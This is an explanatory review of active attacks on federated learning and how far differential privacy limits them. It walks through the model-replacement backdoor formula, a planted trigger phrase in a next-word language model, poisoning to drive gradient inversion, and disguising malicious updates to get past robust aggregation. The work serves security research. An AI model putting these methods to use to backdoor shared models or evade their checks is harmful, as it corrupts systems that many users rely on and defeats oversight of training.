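# Active attacks on federated learning, and how far differentially private noise limits them

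## What is federated learning, and what can a participant who breaks the rules do?

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that many owners hold, without gathering that data in one place. Each owner's phone or computer, called the client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. A central server combines these changes into a new shared model and sends it out again. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. The researchers worked at Google and had phones in mind, because people's photos and messages make good training data but are often private. According to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), by 2019 Google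 was training parts of its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple was using the method for its own keyboard and the "Hey Siri" voice trigger. Others have proposed it for groups of organisations, for uses such as mining health records or discovering drugs.

Each participant in federated learning has to trust others whose conduct it cannot observe. The server never sees a client's data, so it cannot tell whether an update came from honest training. A client cannot see what the server does with its update, or whether other clients received the same model. A dishonest client or server can exploit this to change how the shared model behaves or to extract other participants' private data. One proposed way to limit both harms is to cap the size of every update and then add random noise, with the amount set by a mathematical standard called differential privacy. How well this works depends on who adds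 the noise, whose data it hides and how many participants are dishonest.

### One round of training

Avent and colleagues describe a round of federated learning in five steps. The server first selects clients from those that qualify; a phone might check in only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the current weights (the numbers that make up the model) and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data and returns an update, which is either the gradient or the change in weights. The server aggregates the updates, often leaving out clients that are slow to respond. It then applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round.

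Federated averaging, the standard way to combine updates, gives each client a say in proportion to its data. Say that client k holds nₖ training examples and that n is the total over all clients in the round. Client k starts from the shared weights w and finishes its training with wₖ, so its update is Δₖ = wₖ − w. The new shared weights are

w′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Suppose a model has a single weight, now at 2.0, and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Local training moves the weight to 2.4 on the first client, 2.1 on the second and 1.8 on the third, so the updates are +0.4, +0.1 and −0.2. The server multiplies each update by that client's share of the examples (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6) and adds the results. The average update is therefore 0.04 + 0.03 − 0.12 = −0.05, and the new weight is 1.95. A real model may have millions of weights, and the server does the same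 calculation for each.

A client may do a lot of computation between downloading the model and replying. In the 2016 algorithm, it makes E passes over its nₖ examples in batches of size B, or about E·nₖ/B small training steps, and reports once at the end. McMahan and colleagues designed it this way to save communication, and it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a scheme in which clients return one gradient at a time. This design also means that the server receives the result of a long private computation that it cannot repeat.

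Suppose the first client in the example reports +40 instead of +0.4. The average update becomes 3.91 and the weight rises to 5.91, although this client holds only a tenth of the data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme in which each client also reports its own example count, so the client may be able to inflate that number too.

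### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal a user's data even though it doesn't contain the raw data. Some keyboard models have a weight for each word in the vocabulary that changes only if the user typed that word, so anyone who sees one user's update can tell which words they typed from its non-zero entries. The server doesn't need individual updates, because averaging requires only their sum. Bonawitz and colleagues designed a protocol for secure aggregation, which shows the server only that sum.

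Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed value, as on a clock, so that each masked update looks like a random number. For example, suppose three clients hold the values 12, 5 and 20, and the arithmetic wraps at 100. The first and second agree on the mask 30, the first and third on 81, and the second and third on 47. The first client sends 12 + 30 + 81 = 123, which wraps to 23. The second sends 5 − 30 + 47 = 22. The third sends 20 − 81 − 47 = −108, which wraps to 92. The server adds 23, 22 and 92 to get 137, which wraps to 37, the sum of the original values 12, 5 and 20.

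When a phone loses its connection in the middle of a round, the masks it shares with other clients no longer cancel. Each client therefore splits its secrets into encrypted shares beforehand and passes them to the others, so that enough survivors can rebuild the missing masks. But if the server declares a client missing and its update then arrives, the server can remove the masks and read the update. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by giving each client a second, private mask. The server may ask the survivors for either a client's pairwise masks or its private mask, and an honest survivor never reveals both.

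The number of clients that must cooperate to rebuild a secret depends on how the server might misbehave. More than half is enough if the server follows the protocol. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server may lie about who dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some clients' devices. The design leaves one gap open, because phones can reach each other only through the server. A server that cheats during the first exchange of keys can therefore place itself between any two clients. In the early protocols, every client shares a mask with every other. SecAgg+, from 2020, has each client share masks with only a few random neighbours, which cuts the server's overhead from the order of N² to N log N for N clients, according to *DisAgg* (2026), a paper on a newer protocol.

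The sum itself may still leak information. The server also cannot check that individual updates are well formed, because it cannot see them. Avent and colleagues list this among the protocol's limitations. The masks that protect honest clients from a prying server would also hide a dishonest client's false +40.

### Clipping and noise

Clipping puts a ceiling on what any one client can contribute. If an update Δ is longer than a bound S, clipping shrinks it to length S, and otherwise leaves it alone:

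clip(Δ) = Δ · min(1, S / ‖Δ‖)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length of Δ. With S = 1, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and a fifth of the length. In the three-client example, a bound of 0.5 reduces the false +40 to +0.5 and leaves the honest updates unchanged. The average update is then −0.04, close to the honest average of −0.05.

That result assumes someone enforces the bound. A server that sees each update can clip it. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, so clients have to clip their own updates. A dishonest client can skip this step unless the protocol can verify that each update was clipped.

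McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, combined clipping with noise to train a model that predicts the next word a person will type. The amount of noise follows from the sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing one client can change the result. For an average over about m equally weighted clients, clipping brings the sensitivity down to S/m. The server then adds to each weight a random draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation

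σ = z · S / m

where z is the noise multiplier. Their main run used S = 15, about 5,000 users per round and σ = 0.003, which works out at z = 1. The typical noise on a weight was therefore as large as the biggest push that one user could have given it. The choice of S cuts both ways, because a low bound distorts honest updates and a high one calls for more noise, and they settled it by trial.

With 763,430 users, the noisy model predicted 17.5% of words correctly, the same as the model without noise. But it needed 5,000 users per round instead of 100, and roughly 60 times as much computation overall. Noise of a fixed size matters less when it is spread over more clients, so these methods suit large populations.

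### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy (DP) compares two datasets, d and d′, that are the same except for one unit of data. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ O] + δ

One unit of data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely as it would otherwise be, apart from a small allowance δ. This bound holds regardless of what else an observer knows. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. The next-word model had ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, so its factor was about 100. That is a loose bound, but it describes the worst case, and the real leakage may be much smaller. McMahan and colleagues calculated that the same training on 100 million users would reduce ε to 1.2 and the factor to 3.3.

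Every round releases new information about the same people, so the privacy loss adds up. The 2017 paper tracks it with a method called the moments accountant. With a million users, 10,000 of them in each round, and z = 1, ε is 1.73 after one round, 3.06 after a thousand and 8.49 after ten thousand. With only 1,000 users in each round, ε is 1.39 after ten thousand rounds, because each person takes part less often.

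The definition leaves open what "one unit" is, and the guarantee means little until that is specified. Under sample-level DP, d and d′ differ in a single training record. Under user-level DP, they differ in everything that one client contributes. On a keyboard, each typed word is a training example, so a person who types the same password twenty times contributes it twenty times, and hiding any one of those records leaves the other nineteen in place. A sample-level guarantee implies a weaker one for many records at once, called group privacy, but McMahan and colleagues found that relying on it was impractical for users with thousands of examples. They instead clipped each user's whole update, whereas sample-level procedures clip the gradient of each training example.

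### Who adds the noise

In central DP, the server collects the clients' updates, clips them, sums them and adds noise to the total before anyone else sees it. Clients must trust the server to add the noise and to keep the raw updates private. The privacy guarantee then holds against anyone who sees only the released models, including other clients, the engineers and the public, but not against the server itself.

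With local DP, each client needs to trust only its own device, because it adds enough noise to its own update to protect itself even if every other party is hostile. The drawback is that the noise adds up. The sum of independent noise from n clients has a standard deviation √n times that of a single client's noise, so with 10,000 clients the sum has about 100 times the noise that a trusted server would have added. Avent and colleagues note that Google, Apple and Microsoft have used local DP to find popular items across large user bases, and that Snap has used it to train a spam classifier. They also note that all these deployments needed very large numbers of reports, up to a billion in Snap's case.

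Distributed DP tries to get the accuracy of the first arrangement without its trusted server. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out a complete version. Each client clips its update to length c, rounds it to whole numbers (secure aggregation works only on those), adds a little noise of variance σ² and passes the result through secure aggregation. The server sees a sum with noise of variance about nσ². The guarantee for that sum is approximately

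ε ≈ c / (√n · σ)

in a close relative of (ε, δ)-DP that converts to it. Among 10,000 clients, each needs to add only about a hundredth of the noise, measured by standard deviation, that local DP would demand. In their experiments 16 bits per value were enough to come close to the accuracy of central DP.

A client in this arrangement has to trust the secure aggregation to reveal only the sum, because its own share of noise is too small to protect it. It also has to trust the other clients to add their shares. The n in the formula counts only trustworthy clients, so each client that leaves out its noise weakens the protection of the rest. Terminology varies across the field, and *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) uses "distributed" as another word for the local model.

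### Passive and active adversaries

A passive, or "honest-but-curious", adversary follows the protocol and tries to learn secrets from what it sees. An active adversary departs from the protocol, for example by sending poisoned updates or falsified model parameters. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) give roughly these definitions and both examples in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*.

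Papers on federated learning do not all use "active" and "passive" this way. In *FedSecurity*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Han, Jin and colleagues (2023) link active adversaries to security and passive ones to privacy. Under this definition, every poisoning attack, in which someone corrupts training data or updates to damage the model, is active, and every attempt to reconstruct training data is passive. Avent and colleagues classify adversaries who threaten privacy by their conduct. A malicious client or server can tamper with training, while an honest-but-curious one can only inspect the messages it receives. Li and colleagues also define active and passive by conduct, but then match privacy with the passive adversary and robustness with the active one.

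A server may try to obtain clients' data by interfering with training, for example by sending out altered weights so that clients' updates reveal more than usual. If "privacy attack" implies "passive", this attack fits no category, and a researcher who tests a defence only against a passive observer may judge it safe. Below, "active" describes a participant's conduct, whatever its goal. A participant is an active adversary if it sends false values or misuses its role in the protocol to gain more than observation would give. It may engage in model subversion, which means sending manipulated updates or weights to change what the shared model learns or does. It may also engage in protocol manipulation, which means abusing a step of the procedure, for example by choosing who takes part or omitting required noise.

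| Who deviates | Step | What it does | To what end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Selection | Enrols fake clients (sybils) to take part more often | Either |
| Client | Local training | Alters its training data, for example by swapping labels | Change the model |
| Client | Return of the update | Sends a false or oversized update | Change the model |
| Client | Return of the update | Sends an update that leads others to reveal more in later rounds | Learn data |
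| Client | Adding noise | Leaves out its share | Learn data |
| Server | Selection | Surrounds a target with fake or compromised clients | Learn data |
| Server | Broadcast | Sends altered weights, or different weights to different clients | Learn data |
| Server | Aggregation | Lies about who dropped out, or omits the noise | Learn data |
| Server | Model update | Writes its own changes into the shared model | Change the model |

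Surveys disagree about the last row. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) assigns attacks on the model's performance to clients alone, yet also lists manipulating the global model's parameters among the server's powers. Avent and colleagues are surely right that whoever controls the server can easily carry out such attacks, because the server updates the model. They set this case aside because ordinary data centres face much the same danger.

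### Phones and institutions

How much a dishonest client can do depends heavily on how many other clients there are. Avent and colleagues separate two settings. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other small devices, typically numbering from a million to ten billion. The server picks between 50 and 5,000 for each round and runs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. It does not address clients by name. Most clients are expected to take part at most once, and at least 5% of those picked are expected to fail or drop out. In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, usually between 2 and 100. Their identities are known, they are almost always available, and most take part in every round.

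Suppose a server draws 1,000 phones at random from 100 million in each of 1,000 rounds. An attacker with one phone has about a 1% chance of ever taking part. To make up 1% of the participants, it would need a million phones or a million convincing sybils (fake clients). These odds assume an honest draw, and a dishonest server can choose any phones it likes. If the clients are instead ten hospitals that all take part in every round, one dishonest hospital is a tenth of the participants. It receives the full model each round, so it can see how its last update worked and adjust the next. This helps the attacker because poisoning and backdoor attacks (a backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chose) typically need repeated participation to succeed, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025), which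 classes them as "continuous".

The two settings also differ in how much noise they can tolerate. For the same noise multiplier z, the noise on the average is proportional to S/m, so it is 500 times as large with ten hospitals as with 5,000 phones in a round. The noise needed to hide a whole hospital can easily obscure what the ten have learned together. A consortium of hospitals therefore has a strong reason to settle for sample-level DP, which hides any single patient's record but gives a much weaker guarantee for the hospital as a whole.

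## How can a dishonest client make others reveal their data?

A client never sees another client's update. But each time it takes part, it receives the latest shared model, which everyone's updates have shaped, and can compare it with the version it received before. A passive client can only search the differences for traces of other people's data, while an active client can also choose its own update so that the others' next updates leave clearer traces. Secure aggregation does little to prevent this, because the attacker works from the shared model, which the server sends to every client.

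### A false label that draws out detail

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz introduced what they called active inference attacks in *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017). Their attacker is an ordinary participant that wants to find out what the examples look like in a class for which only other participants hold data. It knows the class names because all participants agree on them before training. It does not control the server, and it takes its turn and uploads the right amount of data like everyone else.

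The attacker uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, the discriminator scores them, and training adjusts the generator until its images score well. Training the discriminator normally requires real images, but the attacker can use the shared model as the discriminator because it has already learned from the victim's data. Hitaj and colleagues compare the generator to a police artist who has never seen the suspect and draws the face from a witness's reactions.

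Suppose the victim's phone holds photos of Alice, and the attacker has declared a class of its own called Eve. The attack then runs as follows:

1. All participants train honestly until the shared model is fairly accurate.
2. The attacker downloads the model and trains its generator to produce images that the model classifies as Alice.
3. It labels these images "Eve", adds them to its training data, trains its local model and uploads the result.
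4. The victim downloads a model that now mistakes some images of Alice for Eve. To separate the real photos from the fakes, the victim's local training has to pick up finer details of Alice's face, and these go into the victim's next update.
5. The attacker downloads the new model, which is a better judge of Alice's face than the last one, and returns to step 2.

Without the false label, the attack would be passive. Hitaj and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with two participants who had no digits in common. The attacker's images of zeros and threes were sharper with the false label, even after only 50 passes through the data per participant. They judged this by eye, so the size of the gain is unknown. The passive version is still a common concern. For example, *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes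 curious clients that upload honest parameters and run a GAN whose discriminator has the same architecture as the shared model.

A harder test divided 400 photos of 40 people among 40 honest participants, so that each held the photos of one person, and gave the attacker no data. The attacker's generator still reproduced the target's face. The attack depends on the shared model learning its task, and good images began to appear once the model's accuracy reached about 80%.

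The participants in these experiments took turns changing a shared set of parameters, so the attacker's upload reached the next participant unaveraged. Hitaj and colleagues expected the attack to work equally well in Google's federated learning, which averages clients' updates in rounds, but did not test it there. With thousands of clients in each round, one client's false label would change the shared model very little. Averaging would not weaken the passive version of the attack in the same way, since that version needs only an accurate model.

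The generator produces typical members of a class and does not copy training records, so how much it reveals depends on what the class contains. When Hitaj and colleagues targeted a class of about 6,000 pictures of horses, the generated images showed that the class held animals, probably horses. An attacker could learn this even if the class had a meaningless name. When a class consists of ten photos of one person, the generator produces pictures of that person.

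The researchers acknowledge that their results "may or may not be regarded as privacy violations". Imitations of ordinary medical records may tell the attacker nothing of interest, but if all the victim's patients have cancer, the generator's imaginary patients will too. From speech recordings, the generator would produce babble, which might still reveal the language or whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The researchers accept that some people would not object to a reconstruction of Alice's face, because it is not one of her actual photos, although it could still show that she wears glasses. Sample-level DP does not prevent any of this, because a class looks much the same with or without any one record.

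### Raising the error on a record and watching it fall

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) defines a privacy leak more narrowly, as only what an attacker can learn about the training data that a model trained on other data of the same kind would not have revealed. The appearance of horses is not a leak by this definition, because a model trained on other horse pictures would also have revealed it. The attacker in the paper already has a particular record and wants to know whether it was in someone's training data. This attack is called membership inference, and it does harm when membership is itself a secret, as it could be for the patients of a cancer clinic.

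Both clients and the server can attack passively or actively. A passive client sees successive versions of the shared model, while a passive server also sees each client's separate updates.

The passive attack relies on the fact that a record's gradient tends to be smaller if the model was trained on that record. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error, on the training records. As the loss on a record approaches its minimum, the record's gradient shrinks towards zero. An attacker who has the weights and the record can calculate this gradient directly. Nasr and colleagues trained a separate neural network to estimate whether a record was in the training data, using the gradients, the loss and the outputs of the model's layers at five points in training.

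The active attacker first makes the model worse at the record x it is asking about:

W ← W + γ · ∂Lₓ/∂W

W stands for the weights, Lₓ for the loss on x, and γ for the step size. The attacker adds the gradient instead of subtracting it as in ordinary training, which raises the loss on x. If another participant holds x, that participant's next round of training quickly reduces the unusually large loss. If nobody holds x, no one's training corrects the loss directly, and it grows as the attacker repeats the step. Suppose the attacker raises the loss on two records from 0.5 to 2.0. If the next shared model has a loss of 0.7 on one and 1.8 on the other, the first was probably in someone's training data.

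A server can do the same, and it can also isolate its victim by withholding everyone else's updates. The victim then in effect trains a model alone, and traces of its data build up from round to round because averaging no longer dilutes them.

Nasr and colleagues tested these attacks with four participants. Half of the test records were members of the training data, so guessing would score 50%. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, Texas100 contains hospital discharge records, and Purchase100 contains shopping histories. DenseNet and AlexNet are image classifiers.

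| Data and model | Client, passive | Client, raises loss | Server, passive | Server, raises loss | Server, isolates victim | Server, does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| Texas100 | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 71.7% |
| Purchase100 | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 82.5% |

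A client gained between 3.2 and 4.5 percentage points by becoming active. The active attack was tested on only 100 members and 100 non-members, so chance alone could shift a result by about three points. The gain is modest but probably real, since it appears in all four rows. Seeing more of the updates mattered more than being active. A passive server did at least as well as an active client in every row because it saw each participant's updates separately. Secure aggregation would remove the server's advantage but would not affect the client's attack.

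These results also come from conditions that favour the attacker. For CIFAR-100, the attacker trained its inference network on 15,000 records that it already knew to be in the training data. In a further test with AlexNet, a passive client's accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. (The main results give 73.1% for four, which is some indication of how much the figures vary.) A passive server reached 85.1% when it observed AlexNet between the 100th and 300th passes through the data, but only 57.4% when it did so between the 5th and 25th. A hospital that takes part in every round of a small consortium might well meet these conditions, but a phone that takes part once among thousands would not.

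More recent work has found larger gains from active attacks, and has added a way to hide them. Many servers that worry about poisoning use robust aggregation, which discards or plays down updates that look unlike the rest. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, designed a membership attack to get past it. Their attacker trains on the target records with wrong labels, and later checks whether the shared model classifies them correctly anyway. If it does, an honest client probably holds them with the right labels. To disguise the update, the attacker mixes in a gradient from correctly labelled records:

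g = α · g_attack + g_mask

The dishonest client chooses the masking records and the weight α so that its false update g points as far as possible from the honest updates, but no further than the two most different honest updates point from each other. The false update is then not the obvious outlier, and the server may discard an honest one instead.

On Texas100, with plain averaging and data spread evenly over the clients, Mo and colleagues report 64.3% accuracy for a passive attack, 82.6% for Nasr's method of raising the loss and 89.7% for their own method. These figures assume an attacker who can see the honest clients' updates, which a client normally cannot. When the attacker could see only its own updates, the figures were 58.7%, 77.3% and 84.3%. Raising the loss gained at least 18 points in both cases, compared with four in the earlier study of the same data. Part of the difference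 may be due to scoring, because Mo and colleagues count accuracy in the attack's best round, which a real attacker could not identify without knowing the right answers. They too found that one malicious client did worse as the total number of clients rose from 8 to 30.

### Rebuilding records from the combined update

Membership inference is of no use to an attacker who does not already have the record. Gradient inversion tries to recover the record itself. The attacker starts with random noise in place of the data, calculates the gradient that this dummy record would produce, and keeps adjusting the dummy until its gradient matches the one it observed. In symbols, it looks for the x̂ that minimises

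‖∇L(x̂) − g‖²

where g is the observed gradient. Most attacks of this kind assume a server that can see one client's g. A client sees only the combined result, but under plain averaging it can work out the change in the shared model between rounds and subtract its own contribution. What remains is the sum of everyone else's. Wilson, in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data*, showed that a client which follows the protocol can reconstruct other clients' images from consecutive updates in this way. Wilson then sharpened the images with diffusion models, a type of image generator. This makes them easier to recognise, though an image generator can also fill in plausible detail that was never in the victim's photo.

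The main obstacle for a dishonest client is that many records are mixed together in the sum. Wei, Zhang and colleagues proposed poisoning the model first to get round this in *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (2023), and developed the idea in *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (2025). In the later paper, the attacker picks a class and sends an update that makes the shared model bad at recognising it. When honest clients train on this model, their records from that class produce very large gradients, which dominate the combined update. For example, if 32 records each contribute a gradient of length 1, each accounts for about 3% of the total length. If poisoning raises one gradient to 60 and leaves the others alone, its share rises to about 66%. Clipping every record's gradient at length 1 would bring the share back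 to 3%, while a looser bound would still leave the target record with a larger share than the others.

The attacker can choose the class of the record it gets, but not the specific record. Unlike Hitaj's generator, the method is designed to recover actual training examples. Wei and colleagues report that it restored samples from batches of 32 even when the attacker knew nothing about the data's distribution, whereas earlier methods produced only noise. They also blended the malicious update with an honest one to get it past four kinds of robust aggregation.

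### When a defence helps the attacker

In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked how such an attacker, which they call a "maliciously curious" client, fares against the usual defences. The other clients may use local DP, and the server may use robust aggregation. The attacker may poison its data or falsify its gradients, which makes it look like a saboteur to the server, but its aim is to reconstruct other clients' data, and it starts with no copy of that data. Yue and colleagues describe their work as the first to define and analyse this threat, but Wei and colleagues had proposed a working attack of the same kind two years earlier, so the claim can hold at most for the theory.

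According to one analysis, a dishonest client can reconstruct other clients' data under standard training protocols. The attack combines poisoning with gradient inversion. The client sends a manipulated update, receives the new shared model, and searches for data that could have produced the change.

Yue and colleagues tested the attack against local DP and robust aggregation, separately and together. Neither defence reliably stopped it, and in some cases the combination leaked more data than using no defence. According to the abstract, a "mistakenly used defense" may improve the quality of the reconstructed images by 10–15% over the baseline. This harm appeared only in some cases, so the evidence supports a warning that a defence can backfire, but not a general estimate of how much worse it makes the leak.

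Robust aggregation could weaken clients' privacy, because averaging protects them from each other by mixing their updates, and a rule that discards updates leaves fewer in the mix. In the extreme case, a well-known rule called Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, so the change in the shared model is one client's update. Mo and colleagues found that the effect can go either way. When the server took the median of the updates instead of the mean, their attack's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 93.0% on unevenly distributed Texas100 data, but fell from 91.3% to 75.3% on evenly distributed CIFAR-10 photographs.

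It is harder to explain how noise could help the attacker. Yue and colleagues note that gradients reveal the most early in training, while the model is still poor, so noise that slows learning might prolong the period in which inversion works. But if a small ε covers all of training, the guarantee tightly limits how much detail anyone can recover about a particular record, whatever the attacker does. An attack could still produce a good-looking reconstruction, because handwritten threes are similar enough that a typical one can be close to the victim's record.

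## How can a dishonest client change what the shared model does?

A client that can falsify its updates to extract other people's data can also falsify them to change the model that everyone receives. For example, it might try to make a keyboard recommend a certain restaurant or a camera misread a certain road sign. It doesn't need to know anything about the other clients to do this.

The attacker can corrupt its training examples or their labels and then train as instructed, which is called data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the whole local computation. It can choose the learning rate, number of passes and training objective, edit the weights after training and before sending them, and change its method from round to round. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) presented model poisoning as a new class of attack. Model poisoning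 includes data poisoning as a special case, because a client that can send any weights can also send those that poisoned data would have produced.

Data poisoning by a single client tends to fail because averaging dilutes the client's update. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) gave one of ten clients up to 1,000 copies of a mislabelled image, and the shared model still classified the image correctly. They note that about 50 poisoned examples can be enough for an attack to succeed in ordinary training on pooled data.

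### Sabotage and backdoors

Raj P V and colleagues call an attack untargeted if it lowers the model's overall performance or stops the model from converging, and targeted if it affects one task without affecting the others. An untargeted attack is easy to notice because anyone who tests the model will see that its accuracy has fallen. A backdoor is a targeted attack and is much harder to notice, because the model works normally on any input the attacker did not choose.

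Some backdoors respond to a trigger that the attacker adds to the input, such as a small pattern of pixels in the corner of an image. The attacker then has to tamper with both the training and the later input. A semantic backdoor responds to a feature of an unmodified input, such as a car's colour or the opening words of a sentence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider semantic backdoors more powerful. An attacker who can alter the pixels of an image can often fool an unpoisoned model anyway. Suppose an attacker wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker has no access to the cars' camera images, so without a backdoor it would have to alter hundreds of billboards. With a semantic backdoor, every car that uses the model misreads the unaltered advertisement.

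### How one update can replace the model

The simplest form of averaging gives each of the m clients in a round an equal say:

w′ = w + (1/m) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)

Suppose client m is the attacker. It has trained a model with weights x that does the ordinary task well and also contains a backdoor, and it wants the next shared model to be x. Setting w′ = x and solving for the attacker's own update gives

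Δₘ = m · (x − w) − (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ₋₁)

The attacker does not know the honest updates, but if they add up to roughly zero it can ignore them:

Δₘ ≈ m · (x − w)

A dishonest client can multiply the change it wants by m, the number of clients whose updates the server averages. The server then divides by m, which cancels the multiplication. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. Their formula includes a server learning rate η, which controls how far the model moves in each round. The server multiplies the sum of the updates by η/N instead of 1/m, where N is the number of clients in the whole population, so the attacker multiplies its change by N/η instead of m.

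For example, suppose ten clients take part and the model has a single weight, now at 2.0, which the attacker wants to move to 2.5. The nine honest updates add up to +0.1. If the attacker sends +0.5, the new weight is 2.0 + 0.6/10 = 2.06, far short of the target. If it sends +5, the new weight is 2.0 + 5.1/10 = 2.51. Plain averaging does not limit the size of an update, though clipping would.

The approximation works best near convergence, when the clients' combined data no longer move the model much in any direction. Each client still sends an update because its photos or vocabulary differ from other people's, but these differences point in different directions and largely cancel. Adding clients does not help the defender, because if the leftover differences are independent, their sum grows only in proportion to √m, while the attacker's update grows in proportion to m.

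Early in training, honest clients all learn the same common words and basic shapes, so their updates reinforce one another. If the nine honest clients in the example each sent +0.4, the new weight would be 2.0 + 8.6/10 = 2.86, well past the attacker's target. Large honest updates in the following rounds would overwrite the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. It soon vanished when planted very early, but tended to last when planted after the first 1,000 rounds. Honest updates should also cancel less reliably in a small group whose members hold very different data, such as a few specialised hospitals.

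### What a single attacker achieved

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on images and text. For images, they divided the 50,000 training photos of CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients and drew ten clients for each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify green cars, cars with racing stripes or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. In the text task, the clients were 83,293 Reddit users with an average of 247 posts each, and 100 took part in each round. The attacker wanted a next-word predictor to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

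In both tasks, one attacker in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100%. That rate is the share of the attacker's test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Accuracy on the main task did not fall. Data poisoning alone could not plant a backdoor in a single round.

The success rate then declined, faster for some backdoors than for others. The striped wall worked better than the green cars, perhaps because honest clients had more pictures resembling green cars and so overwrote that backdoor sooner. Phrases that began with common words also faded quickly, though one of them still worked for more than 20 rounds. Rare phrases have an advantage in this model because 94% of its weights represent individual words, and a client changes only the weights of words in its own data.

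The image results are based on very few photos. CIFAR-10 contains 12 to 30 photos with each of the chosen features. The researchers gave the attacker all but three of them and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the remaining three.

An attacker who controls more clients can expect to take part in more rounds. According to the paper's introduction, model replacement reached a 50% success rate on Reddit with 8 dishonest clients in 80,000, whereas data poisoning needed 400. The results section instead gives 2.5% of the clients for data poisoning, or about 2,000. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many clients. With 100 clients per round, an attacker with 8 in 80,000 would expect to take part about once in 100 rounds. The 50% is an average over 100 rounds, so most of it must come from backdoors that lasted beyond the round in which the attacker planted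 them. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%.

### Why the server cannot inspect the update

A server that could see each client's update could discard one that was a hundred times longer than the rest. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, so it cannot measure or test individual updates, or trace a bad result to its sender. It can test the new shared model, but a backdoored model passes any test that doesn't include the attacker's chosen inputs. The protocol would have to check updates while they are still masked to catch the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues described doing this securely and efficiently as "a difficult open problem".

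Even without secure aggregation, a false update can be hard to spot, because honest clients with unusual data also send unusual updates. The attacks in both 2018 papers exploit this by adding a penalty to the attacker's training objective for updates that look different from honest ones. In the most refined version of Bhagoji and colleagues' attack, the false update performed almost as well as the shared model on test data, and its distance from the other updates was within the normal range for honest updates.

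### A dispute over how long the effect lasts

Bhagoji and colleagues studied an attacker with a narrower goal than planting a backdoor. The attacker tried to make the model misclassify one particular example, with no trigger or wider pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the goal was to have the model classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. They ran a similar test on census records, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

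In the main sandal experiment, the attacker was one of ten clients who all took part in every round. By the fourth round the shared model misclassified the sandal with 99% confidence, while still learning to classify other images well. The attacker could speed this up by predicting the other clients' next updates from their last ones. Model replacement multiplies the attacker's entire update, whereas in the stealthier versions of Bhagoji's attack the client multiplies only the part that teaches the false label and otherwise trains normally.

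Each team criticised the other's method. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that boosting the false label makes the model forget it quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round to maintain it. They also said the method changes the label of only one image and fails to converge on large networks. Bhagoji and colleagues objected that model replacement is ineffective before the model has converged.

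Bagdasaryan's own tests partly support the objection to model replacement, since early backdoors soon disappeared. But this weakness is limited, because deployed models often keep training after they converge, and an attacker can wait until then to insert a backdoor. The criticism of Bhagoji's attack is harder to judge because the attacker took part throughout the ten-client experiment, so the experiment provides no evidence that the false label would last after the attacker left.

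### How lasting are newer backdoors?

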